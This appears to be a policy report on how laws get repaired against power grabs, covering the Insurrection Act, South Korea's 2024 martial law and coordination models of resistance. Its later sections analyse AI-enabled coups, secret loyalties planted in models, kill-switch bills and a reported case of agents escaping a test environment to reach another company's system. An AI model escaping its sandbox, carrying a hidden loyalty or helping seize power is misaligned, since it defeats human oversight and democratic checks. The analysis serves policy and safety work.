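Blumenthal and other Democrats had introduced a new reform bill in June 2025, soon after the troops reached Los Angeles. It would narrow the circumstances in which a president can use the Act, give Congress a say in whether a deployment continues and let courts review the decision. Neither chamber had voted on it by early 2026. If it is still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and they would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

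### Why the results differed

| | Electoral count reform (2022) | Repeal of the 2006 expansion (2008) | Wider Insurrection Act reform (proposed since 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who feared the flaw? | Both parties, since either might lose a future count | Governors of both parties | Mostly the president's opponents |
| Did the president support reform? | Yes | He accepted it as part of a bill he wanted | Trump has wanted to keep the power |
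| Had there been a crisis? | A violent attempt to stop the count | No abuse of the new wording | Threats to use the Act, and deployments under another law |
| What did the repair involve? | Precise rules for one day's procedure | Restoring the old text | Deciding when force is justified and who can end it |
| How aware was the public? | Very | Hardly at all | Fairly, but divided by party |

The president's opposition only partly explains why Congress has not reformed the Insurrection Act. Democrats held the presidency and both chambers in 2021 and 2022, soon after Trump had threatened to use the Act, but they reformed only the Electoral Count Act. Nobody had used the Insurrection Act on 6 January, so the attack created less pressure to change it. Limiting the president's use of troops would also have reduced Biden's own power, whereas restricting a future vice president did not.

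The reform is also harder to draft. Almost everyone agrees that a vice president should not choose the winner of an election in which he is a candidate. A rule on deploying troops has to let a president protect schoolchildren in Little Rock against a hostile governor while stopping him from sending soldiers against peaceful protesters. Some legislators who distrust one president may also want the next one to have the power to deploy troops.

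Awareness was not enough to bring reform in either case. Scholars criticised the Electoral Count Act for more than a century, and members of Congress exploited its low threshold for objections without raising it. Heavy newspaper coverage of the Insurrection Act in 2020 and again in 2025 led to bills but no quick reform.

Whether reform requires awareness depends on whose awareness is meant. The 2008 repeal shows that Congress can close a gap most voters know nothing about, at least if the repair is simple and a powerful group wants it. But the governors, the sponsors and the committees that wrote the bill did understand the problem. The Electoral Count Act had no group like the governors pushing to fix it, and years of expert warnings achieved nothing until the public had seen what could happen. Such an event does more than inform people, though, so its effect doesn't show how much knowledge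 alone can do.

Two statutes from one country cannot establish a rule, and these two are unusual because experts had long discussed both in public. If a few officials have ever quietly fixed a dangerous law without explaining why, the change would look routine, and nobody would think to count it as evidence that private briefing can work.

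## Whether an informed public can stop a power grab: South Korea in 2024

People who understand a threat can press for better laws, and they can also resist the threat when it arrives, even if the law still has gaps. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament, the National Assembly. He backed down about six hours later. Opposition politicians had publicly predicted this declaration that summer, but hardly anyone had believed them.

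### Why nobody wants to resist alone

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats limits on a ruler as a coordination problem. A ruler can break the rules if enough people tolerate it. Citizens could stop him by resisting together, but anyone who resists alone suffers for it and achieves nothing. They must therefore agree on what counts as a violation, and each must expect the others to act when they see one. A ruler who expects citizens to resist together has a selfish reason to stay within the limits, so Weingast calls those limits self-enforcing.

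Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, turned the model into a laboratory game with a leader and two citizens, here called Anna and Ben. If the leader leaves them alone and they do nothing, he earns 6 points and they earn 8 each. If he takes points from both, Anna and Ben must each decide whether to resist without knowing what the other will do.

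| | Ben stays home | Ben resists |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna stays home** | Anna 2, Ben 2, leader 12 | Anna 2, Ben 1, leader 12 |
| **Anna resists** | Anna 1, Ben 2, leader 12 | Anna 7, Ben 7, leader 0 |

Anna earns 2 by staying home, whatever Ben does. Resisting earns her 7 if Ben also resists and 1 if he doesn't. She therefore resists if she is sure that he will and stays home if she is sure that he won't, even though her opinion of the leader is the same in both cases. When she is unsure, let *p* be the chance that Ben resists. Resisting then earns her an average of 7*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 6*p*, which is more than 2 when *p* is greater than 1/6. The threshold is higher if resisting alone is worse for her. If she lost 20 points by resisting alone instead of earning 1, she would need to be about 81% sure that Ben would resist.

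A cleverer leader takes only from Anna and gives Ben a share. Ben then earns 9 by staying home and at most 8 by resisting, so he has no selfish reason to help her. A president who attacks his opponents and rewards his own party is using this strategy.

In laboratory experiments, communication helps citizens resist a leader even when their promises aren't binding. Cason and Mui (2007) found in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* that leaders left both citizens alone in 7% of cases when the citizens could not communicate, and in 25–37% when they could. In the one-off games of the 2012 experiment, leaders often targeted a single citizen. Citizens defeated the leader in 110 of 228 cases when both had signalled to each other that they would resist, and in none of 141 cases when neither had. The participants were playing for small sums, though, and faced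 no threat of violence.

Citizens also need a common standard for judging the ruler. Hadfield and Weingast (2014) argue in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* that ordinary people can punish wrongdoing together only if they share a way of deciding what deserves punishment, and that law can provide one if it is public, stable and clear. A law as tangled as the Electoral Count Act of 1887 is a poor standard, because even people who want to defend it may disagree about whether anyone has broken it.

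### Why many private briefings do not add up to a public statement

A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Chwe argues in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that people facing a coordination problem need common knowledge, because each cares what the others will do and therefore what the others know.

In 1996 a firm working for Bob Dole's presidential campaign called more than ten thousand Iowa voters to attack a rival's tax plan. A spokesman said the calls only repeated the campaign's television advertisements. Chwe points out that people who see an advertisement know many others are seeing it too, while people who get a call don't know who else got one.

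Rulers can exploit the difference. Egypt's government faced major riots when it tried to raise the price of bread in 1977, and later made the loaves gradually smaller instead. Each customer could notice the change without being sure how many others had noticed.

Suppose someone briefs 151 legislators, one at a time, about a plan to surround their parliament. Each might be willing to climb the fence if the other 150 would, but for all she knows, she is the only one who has heard. Briefing all 151 in one room would solve this problem among the legislators, but not for the citizens outside or the soldiers, who also have to guess what everyone else will do.

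### A martial law plan in the newspapers

South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency, but he must lift it if a majority of the National Assembly's 300 members, at least 151, demand it. Anyone who wants martial law to last therefore has to stop that vote. In 2018, South Koreans learned that part of their army had considered how to stop one.

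In July of that year the Military Human Rights Center for Korea disclosed what it called a plan for a "self-coup", Aju Business Daily reported. The Defense Security Command, a military counterintelligence unit, had drawn it up in March 2017, when the Constitutional Court was about to decide whether to remove President Park Geun-hye from office. Later in July the presidential office described a 67-page attachment that, according to Aju Business Daily, proposed sending tanks and troops to 494 places and putting parliament, the press and the spy agency under a junta led by the head of the army. According to The Korea Post's *Documents indicate martial law proposal more deliberate than thought*, the unit also wanted to arrest opposition legislators who had joined the protests against Park, partly so that the Assembly could not lift martial law.

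The plan may have been less sinister than it sounded. According to Fox News' *SKorea to probe military plan to quell Park protests*, one of the documents urged caution because the public would dislike martial law, and the army never carried the plan out. Manila Bulletin's *Did S. Korea army plot coup to keep ousted leader in power* (2018) reported that most experts considered another coup extremely unlikely. The government replaced the unit with a new one, but the Assembly passed no law to keep troops out of its building.

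### Warnings that sounded like party politics

In August 2024 Kim Min-seok, a senior legislator in the opposition Democratic Party, suggested that Yoon might be preparing to declare martial law. He was suspicious of Yoon's choice of defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, a retired general who had gone to the same high school as the president. The Democratic Party's leader, Lee Jae-myung, then raised the subject at a meeting with the leader of Yoon's party. Lee spoke of an earlier plan to detain legislators so that they could not vote to lift martial law. His description matches the 2017 plan.

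That September, Kim Min-seok and several colleagues introduced bills to require the Assembly's consent for martial law outside wartime and to let detained legislators vote on ending it. None had passed by December.

The government treated the warnings as absurd. At his confirmation hearing on 2 September, Kim Yong-hyun called talk of martial law "out of date" and asked legislators, "Do you think the military would even follow the order?" (The Korea Times, *Defense minister faces treason charges for proposing declaration of martial law*, 2024). Han Dong-hoon, who led Yoon's party, asked for "even a shred of evidence" (The Korea Times, 2024). Some Democrats retreated to saying only that there were suspicious "circumstances".

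Much of the press agreed with the government. The news report *Democratic Party fans claims Yoon is planning martial rule* (2024) called the claims unsupported and noted that the party said it had sources. Later that month, the column *Wild, wild rumors on declaring martial law* ridiculed Lee's story about detaining legislators, and another column, *The abysmal fall of a former democracy fighter*, called Kim Min-seok's accusations groundless.

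These sceptics were wrong, but they had reason to doubt the claim, because the opposition was accusing its main rival of a terrible crime and had published no proof. Davidson fears that public talk about power grabs will provoke this kind of partisan reaction, and here it damaged the Democrats' credibility. They could hardly have avoided the problem by briefing the government privately, since they suspected the president and his defence minister.

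### The night of 3 December

Yoon made his announcement late on a Tuesday evening, on live television.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 10:27 pm | Yoon declares martial law |
| 11 pm | A military decree bans all political activity, including the Assembly's |
| About 11:50 pm | Special forces begin to land at the Assembly by helicopter |
| About 12:35 am | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
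| About 1 am | The Assembly votes 190 to 0 to demand an end to martial law, and soldiers soon begin to leave |
| About 4:30 am | Yoon announces that he will comply, and his cabinet lifts martial law |

Police had closed the Assembly's gates, so many legislators, including the Speaker, climbed over the fence. Lee broadcast his journey live from his phone and asked citizens to come. Thousands did, and some stood in front of military vehicles. Inside, aides piled furniture against the doors and sprayed fire extinguishers at the soldiers. India TV's *South Korea reforms martial law powers after assembly blockade crisis* (2025) reports that 190 members voted.

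Eighteen of them belonged to Yoon's party. Han, who had mocked the warnings in September, publicly opposed martial law soon after Yoon declared it. He and Lee had disagreed about whether the president would ever do this, but they agreed at once that he must not. Weingast's model requires agreement only on the second point. That agreement was easy to reach because the constitution plainly allows the Assembly to end martial law and nowhere allows the president to close the Assembly.

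About 90 of the ruling party's legislators did not vote, as the game with a favoured citizen would predict. Their absence did not affect the result, because the opposition had won a large majority that April and 172 of its members and allies reached the chamber, 21 more than they needed. If Yoon's party had held a majority, the vote to lift martial law could have failed.

### Did the warnings help?

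The most direct statement on this comes from Kim Hyuntae, who commanded the special forces unit that entered the Assembly building and whom the army later dismissed. In a social media post quoted by The Asia Business Daily, he claimed that the Democratic Party had known about martial law in advance and had "prepared meticulously to respond". His claim is weak evidence because he had led the failed operation and was by then attacking the opposition. He was also claiming that the party knew of the actual plan, not just that it suspected there was one.

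The warnings described the danger accurately. NPR (2024) reported that a week after martial law, a senior counterintelligence officer testified that his commander had asked whether an army bunker in Seoul had room for detained politicians. Prosecutors have accused Kim Yong-hyun of sending troops to the Assembly to block the vote, according to PBS's *South Korean prosecutors indict ex-Prime Minister Han*. Legislators who had heard Lee's warning, or remembered the 2017 plan, had good reason to hurry to the chamber before anyone could stop them. Some plausibly did so for that reason, but they might have gone anyway, since the constitution gave them an obvious job.

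The warnings probably had less effect on citizens. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*, an article written that month, reports that almost no one saw martial law coming and that most people had brushed off Kim Min-seok's August prediction as partisan talk. They were not foolish to ignore him. The day after the vote, The Korea Times' *Lawmaker says he's '100 percent certain' of second martial law declaration* (2024) credited him with that prediction and reported his new one, of a second declaration, which did not come true.

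Two officers gave other reasons for holding back, and neither reason depended on the opposition's warnings. The head of the army's special forces testified that Yoon had telephoned and told him to break down the doors and drag the legislators out. He said he did not pass the order on because it was clearly illegal and his soldiers would have had to answer for it afterwards. An officer who controlled the airspace over central Seoul testified that he had held up the helicopters for about forty minutes because nobody would tell him what they were for.

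### Other reasons why martial law failed

Many South Koreans remember the previous period of martial law or have heard about it from their parents. In May 1980 General Chun Doo-hwan extended martial law to the whole country, and troops killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands, during an uprising in the city of Gwangju. *12.12: The Day*, a film about the December 1979 coup that brought Chun to power, came out in late 2023 and sold about 13 million tickets in a country of about 52 million people.

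Chwe counts shared history as a source of common knowledge. From 1982, a church in the East German city of Leipzig held peace prayers every Monday. When anger with the government rose in October 1989, as many as 325,000 people turned up on Monday evenings, because everyone already knew when and where to meet. In Seoul, the Assembly was a similarly obvious place to meet. A citizen who heard the words "martial law" could guess that others would think of 1980, know that only the Assembly could lift it, and go there.

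Live broadcasting did that night what the September warnings had failed to do. Yoon himself told the whole country at once what he was doing. Lee's video and the television pictures then showed viewers that others were already resisting, which raised *p* in Anna's terms. Earlier plotters seized the radio station first to prevent this.

Yoon also planned poorly. He acted when most people were still awake and many legislators were in Seoul, and he left the telephone and internet networks running. His troops arrived more than an hour after his speech. According to the charges on which the courts have convicted him, he had ordered secret drone flights over Pyongyang around October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext, but the North did not strike back. If it had, many South Koreans might have thought martial law was justified, and the agreement that the resistance depended on could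 have broken down.

When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the quick end of martial law to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Nobody can say which mattered more. The crowd might not have stopped troops who were willing to hurt people, but it gave the troops more reason to hesitate.

Public understanding was therefore important, but most of it was long-standing, general knowledge of the constitutional rule and the country's history. Supporters of openness can cite this, because that knowledge would have been no use if it had been kept secret. There is much less evidence that publicising the particular danger changed the outcome.

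There is also no sign that publicity taught the plotters their method. Yeo In-hyung, the officer who asked about the bunker, ran the successor to the unit that wrote the 2017 plan. Anyone who reads the constitution can also see that the vote is the obstacle.

### What the country changed afterwards

The Assembly amended the Martial Law Act on 3 July 2025. International IDEA's *Republic of Korea* (2025) explains that the new rules bar anyone from obstructing legislators on their way into the Assembly, and bar soldiers and police from entering without the Speaker's approval. The president must also give the Assembly the minutes of the cabinet meeting on martial law, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kwon Hyangyeop*. An April 2025 draft set maximum prison terms of three years for unlawful entry and five for obstructing a legislator, according to The Asia Business Daily.

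The repair time was seven months counting from Yoon's declaration, and almost seven years counting from the publication of the 2017 plan. As with the Electoral Count Act, legislators closed the gap only after someone had tried to exploit it. By then Lee had won the presidency, so the bill no longer needed Yoon's signature.

Changing the constitution has been harder. In May 2026 six parties proposed an amendment under which martial law would lapse unless the Assembly approved it within 48 hours. The amendment needed 191 of 286 votes. Yoon's former party boycotted the first vote, according to The Standard's *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*, and then blocked a second attempt with a filibuster. In July the Assembly's new Speaker proposed preparing another amendment in 2027, as Ryu and Choi (2026) report in *Korea's national assembly speaker proposes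 constitutional amendment on martial law*. The public was unusually well informed about this vulnerability, but a minority of legislators could still block the strongest repair.

The courts have severely punished those responsible. Yoon received a life sentence for insurrection in February 2026. He has appealed, prosecutors want the death penalty, and the Seoul High Court will rule on 26 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*, 2026). In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for offences that included denying cabinet members their right to deliberate and using his guards to resist arrest (ABC News, *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). On 4 December an appeal court cut his sentence in the drone case from 30 years to 23 (Xinhua, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to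 23 years*, 2026). JURIST's *Former South Korea justice minister sentenced to 25 years imprisonment* lists sentences of 30 years for Kim Yong-hyun in the insurrection case and 23 for the former prime minister. A future president's aides will know about these sentences and will know that their colleagues do too.

### If the soldiers had been machines

If Yoon had sent armed drones and robots that obeyed whoever held his office, they could have closed every entrance to the National Assembly within minutes of his speech. No airspace controller would have asked what they were for, and no general would have worried about being prosecuted.

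The payoff table has so far assumed that resistance succeeds whenever Anna and Ben both join in. Let *s* be the chance that their joint resistance succeeds, and suppose that failing together leaves each of them with 1 point, the same as failing alone. Even if Anna is certain that Ben will join her, resisting earns her an average of 1 + 6*s*, so it is worthwhile only if *s* is above one in six. If she loses 20 points when resistance fails, because machines shoot people who climb the fence, *s* has to be above 81%. Soldiers who hesitate keep *s* high, but obedient machines could push it close to zero. Common knowledge would then help the president, because everyone would know that resistance was hopeless and that everyone else knew it too.

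Some of the defence would survive for a while, because a partly automated army still needs people to maintain, supply and direct it, and they can refuse. The Assembly could also let its members vote from anywhere, which would make a blockade of the building less useful. But a vote ends martial law only if the forces in the street obey it, and machines would do so only if somebody had designed them to. In 2024 the soldiers began to leave soon after the vote, more than three hours before Yoon agreed to lift martial law.

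The 2025 amendment leaves much of this work undone. Its ban on entering the Assembly works by deterring people, who can read it and may fear prison. It can't deter a drone, only the person giving the order, who may expect to win. To make the machines themselves follow the ban, legislators would have to require manufacturers to build it in, along with a secure way for the Speaker to signal to the machines that the Assembly has voted. They would have to do this before the army bought the machines, years before the public could watch a crisis on television.

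The public would then need to understand the danger when warnings are easiest to dismiss. In September 2024, Kim Yong-hyun tried to reassure legislators by asking whether the military would even follow the order, and nobody in the room could be certain of the answer. A president with an automated army could run a simulation to find out whether it would obey.

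## What lawmakers and voters know about AI and power, and what the law covers

American legislators have written many AI laws and bills since President Yoon sent soldiers into South Korea's National Assembly in December 2024. Three states now regulate the most advanced models, and Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in Congress by September 2026. The state laws and the best-known federal bills mostly deal with AI that helps terrorists or escapes human control, and they barely address the risk that someone will take power using AI that follows their instructions.

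### What the polls measured

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 US adults, half said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 10% were more excited than concerned, and most of the rest felt both equally. People could be concerned about their jobs, their children's schoolwork or threats to democracy, so we can infer little from these results about their views on power grabs.

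A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults that August came a little closer. It found that 77% worried about people using AI to stir up political chaos. It also found that 48% thought the government should never use AI to choose the target of a military strike, while 24% thought it should be allowed to. But "political chaos" probably makes people think of fake videos more readily than of a president with a robot army. The question about strikes was about whether a machine should choose whom to kill, and a voter could object to that but still be comfortable with a drone that fires only when the president orders it to.

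The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said that 81% of voters in the group's own pre-election poll wanted candidates who support AI safety (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). The article doesn't describe the sample or give the question's wording, and few people would tell a pollster that they oppose safety.

To measure concern about power grabs, a pollster would have to name both the person and the act. She might ask, "How worried are you that a president could use AI-controlled weapons to stay in office illegally?" and then ask the same about the head of an AI company seizing control of the government. It would also help to ask half the sample about a Democratic president and half about a Republican one. If the answers differed a lot by party, they would reflect which politicians people distrust, which is a poor basis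 for a law that has to restrain presidents of both parties.

### Three states, one definition

California enacted its law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, a week after President Trump issued an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). New York amended its law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it now closely resembles California's. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first state law to require independent safety audits.

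All three laws apply to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. They place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage "catastrophic risk", so the definition of that term determines which risks the framework must cover.

The text of the Californian law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a very large harm. A single incident must either kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things:

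1. Give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
3. Evade the control of its developer or user.

New York's definition, which IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* sets out in full, is the same. So is the one in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed text that preceded the signed law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine compared the three definitions after the Illinois legislature passed the bill, and its *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them virtually identical.

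No state court seems likely to have tested this wording yet, and judges might read it differently, but on its face it gives these results:

| What happens | Is it the kind of harm the laws cover? |
|---|---|
| A model that nobody is supervising hacks a power grid and causes $2 billion of damage | Yes |
| A model with a secret loyalty ignores the army's orders and kills 60 people | Probably, since it has evaded its user's control |
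| Drones kill 60 protesters on a president's orders | Probably not, since they obey their user and a person is supervising them |
| A president uses drones to close the legislature, and nobody is hurt | No |
| An executive plants a secret loyalty for use in a bloodless takeover | No, unless large casualties or damage are foreseeable |
| A company gains control over ministries and elections during ten years | No, since there is no single incident |

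The drafters were worried about AI acting without a human in charge, whereas a power grab is dangerous because a human is in charge. The definition partly covers a secret loyalty because it hides from the army who is really giving the orders. That reason wouldn't apply to a loyalty the president had openly ordered.

The definition also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". That wouldn't exempt a coup, which is unlawful, and states have little power to regulate federal operations anyway. But the exclusion may cover steps that make a coup possible. A company that sold the army drones programmed to follow the commander in chief would be assessing an ordinary contract, which might be legal if Davidson is right about current law. New York and Illinois also define a "person" as an individual or nongovernmental body, and only a person can be a frontier developer. If the federal government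 merged the leading companies into its own project, that project would apparently fall outside both laws.

The risk of AI-enabled coups was not an obvious one for legislators to cover in SB 53. California's governor had vetoed a stronger bill in 2024, and a State Assembly analysis described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" built on transparency. The law's opening findings list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the dangers that experts had raised. Forethought's report on coups had been out for only five months when the law passed.

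### Duties that might help anyway

A law can obstruct a plot that its drafters never thought about. Under all three laws, a large developer must explain in its framework how it protects unreleased models from unauthorised changes by "internal or external parties". An engineer who wanted to plant a secret loyalty without his employer's knowledge would have to get past those protections, but a chief executive might not, because he could authorise the change himself.

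The framework must also cover risks from the company's own use of its models, because an executive with exclusive access could do a lot of damage before the company releases anything to the public. In California, large developers send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's emergency office, normally every three months. The developers write the summaries themselves, and the summaries are exempt from the public records law, so this part of the transparency law informs the state but not the public.

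Illinois goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028. The engrossed bill bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. This is much better than letting the company choose what to show the auditor. But the auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, and those requirements don't cover whom the model would obey in a constitutional crisis.

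Developers also may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their frameworks. An executive who lied about his model's loyalties could argue that the lie concerned neither. In Illinois the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company with the full set of duties, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue, which would hardly deter an executive who expected to control the state. Private citizens cannot sue under the Illinois law, so the protest organiser in the earlier example could not use it to demand a missing audit.

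The simplest repair would be to add a fourth item to the list, covering a model built to secretly serve a person or group, or to help anyone take or keep public office unlawfully. This item would need its own threshold, because a bloodless coup injures nobody and may damage no property. California's procedure for updating its law may not lead to this change. From January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend changes each year to the definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of frontier developer, but it has no instruction to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

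### A public fight over two uses of Claude

The federal government's use of AI became a public issue in early 2026, when Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed over how the military could use Claude. The department wanted permission for all lawful uses, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The company refused to give way, and it sued after Trump told federal agencies in late February to stop using its products and the defence secretary moved to label it a risk to the military's supply chain.

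The department reasonably argued that elected officials should decide how the armed forces operate, and that a private company able to veto their decisions has power nobody voted to give it. But allowing "all lawful uses" would permit any harmful use of the model that the statutes fail to prohibit.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly pointed to one such gap. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and until recently nobody had the staff to combine them all. AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. Amodei argued against fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thought current models were not reliable enough, though he also wanted proper oversight of such weapons.

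The dispute was close to an ideal test of the case for openness. A well-known company had described a specific political vulnerability, newspapers had covered the quarrel for weeks, and legislators could follow it without a security clearance. Each party could also choose a named villain, as Davidson had feared.

By June, senators including Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin, Mark Kelly and Kirsten Gillibrand had introduced proposals on autonomous weapons and military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The sponsors were mainly Democrats, but on 10 June the Republican-majority Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that included a version of these rules. That version drew largely on a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier.

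The draft had detailed rules on one subject of the dispute, autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association found its protections against the other, domestic surveillance, less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals, even though surveillance was the gap Amodei had described most exactly. Not all of the weapons rules originated with the dispute. The draft's ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon, for example, goes back to a bipartisan proposal from 2023.

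### What the defence bill would require

The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons already requires people to use "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't clearly define the phrase. The Senate draft would put that requirement into law and partly define it. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, interrupt it and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected its targets. The department would have to test the system under realistic conditions and keep a database of failures and near misses.

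Putting this in a statute would make it harder to undo. The records would also help a court or a congressional committee find out who had ordered an attack. But the office that would test the systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, and the same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The draft's main principle is that commanders and operators should keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Kelly, whose work went into the text, wanted to make sure humans retain authority over lethal force. This is a sensible protection against malfunctioning drones, but it does nothing to stop a commander from misusing them. If a president ordered drones to surround Congress, and an officer he chose supervised them carefully,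 with a manual override and excellent records, they would meet the standard.

A coup requires control by one person, or by a few who agree with him. To address this, Davidson and colleagues proposed that no single person be allowed to direct enough automated forces to seize the state. Human control and shared control are easy to confuse, and a legislator could vote for the first believing she had secured the second. The draft also proposes a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. That would be a natural place to require several signatures for a major domestic deployment, but it could instead make the machines easier to concentrate.

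The draft's list of rules that weapons must comply with has a similar gap. It includes international law, treaties, the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement and the department's own policy, but not the Constitution. The omission was surely unintentional, and the list was evidently written with foreign battlefields in mind. The Constitution binds the army whatever the bill says, but the list is about what the systems themselves must be able to do. The department's policy might fill the gap, but the president's appointees write it.

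The bill moved slowly. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing that text with the Senate committee's in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A week later, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to include strong limits in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Nearly eight months after the dispute with Anthropic came to a head, it had led to a serious draft but had not yet led to a statute.

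### The president's missing staff

In a lecture at the University of Toledo in October 2025, Rozenshtein explained why such limits matter beyond the army. He argued that human limitations still constrained presidents even as they gained a great deal of power over the past century, and that AI removes those constraints. The lecture's title refers to the theory of the unitary executive, which holds that the Constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch. Even a president who wins that argument in court can't watch all of the branch's roughly two million civilian employees, and they can delay, leak, misunderstand or refuse.

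Suppose a president wants to punish his opponent's donors by having the tax agency audit every one of them. Today he would need hundreds of officials, one of whom would probably call a journalist. An AI system that ran the agency could select the donors and start the audits overnight, and no official would have to know why those names were on the list. The president's legal authority would be the same in both cases.

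O'Keefe and colleagues propose law-following AI for this kind of situation. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to the people they work for and willing to break the law for them. A law-following agent would refuse the audits, because federal law already forbids a president to request an audit of a particular taxpayer. Refusal once depended on an official who knew that law and was brave enough to act on it, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues would build the refusal into the AI.

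Suppose the president asks instead for everything the government can lawfully buy about the same donors. A law-following agent might compile the files without hesitation. Congress never decided that this should be legal, because it never had to consider a government that could afford the labour. Human officials may also have refused to do things that no statute forbids, out of decency or fear of embarrassment, and an agent that followed only the law would not refuse for those reasons.

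Law-following AI therefore makes it more urgent to repair old statutes. It is still one of the better ideas available. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, told 80,000 Hours that it seemed a good, robust policy for government systems, but she doubted that existing efforts would bring it about unless somebody worked on it specifically. The Senate draft tends to support her doubt. It requires weapons to comply with the laws of war because generations of military lawyers have thought about those laws, and no equally established profession studies whether a drone would obey a Supreme Court ruling.

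### Who would hold the kill switch?

A different kind of incident moved Congress most in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and gained unauthorised access to a system belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Shortly afterwards, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, worked on the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Giella, the act would require developers of the most powerful AI to maintain a way to suspend or shut it down. It would also authorise the secretary of homeland security, the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence to step in if a system was causing harm.

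This bill is attractive if the danger is a rogue model. Lieu wanted the government to have "clear authority and process" for shutting such models down. The bill could also stop an executive whose company was turning its models against the state.

But all three officials work for the president, who can dismiss them. In a disputed election, the opposition's lawyers, several newspapers and a few state governments might all depend on one company's model to check the president's claims. The secretary of commerce could declare that the model is causing harm by spreading dangerous falsehoods and order the company to suspend it. A court might eventually rule against the order, but by then the votes would have been counted, and the government's own AI would have kept running throughout.

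Hadshar described this problem in general terms, saying that some safeguards may just shift the risk of a power grab from one actor to another without clearly reducing the total risk. Audits for secret loyalties make a coup by a company harder, but might also weaken companies as a check on the government. She imagined a well-meaning company that builds a hidden loyalty into its AI systems so that it can deactivate them if the government misuses them. An audit would find and remove that loyalty. Government oversight of AI companies has the same drawback in reverse.

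It would be odd for a democracy to depend on the well-meaning company, because the next chief executive would inherit the hidden switch. Still, her point about totals is right. Suppose that over some period a company and a president each have a 4% chance of seizing power, and that only one of them can succeed. The total is 8%. A kill switch cuts the company's chance to 2% but raises the president's to 7%, because he can use it to silence his critics' AI, so the total rises to 9%. If a court had to approve each shutdown and the president's chance rose only to 5%, the total would fall to 7%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the example shows that a safeguard can work as intended and still increase the total risk, and that what seems like a drafting detail, such as requiring court approval, may determine whether it does.

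Several changes would help. The law could let officials suspend a model immediately, but have the suspension lapse after two days unless a judge extended it. It could also require them to notify the leaders of both parties in Congress at once, forbid shutdowns based on a model's political output, and cover the government's own models as well as everyone else's. A rogue model may leave no time for a hearing, so a judge's approval would have to come afterwards. The president could misuse the power in the meantime, and even two days could matter around an election. Bill Gates has suggested requiring companies to monitor their models instead, arguing that today's AI can still be shut down. Monitoring would tell officials more about how people use AI while giving them less power over which models people can use.

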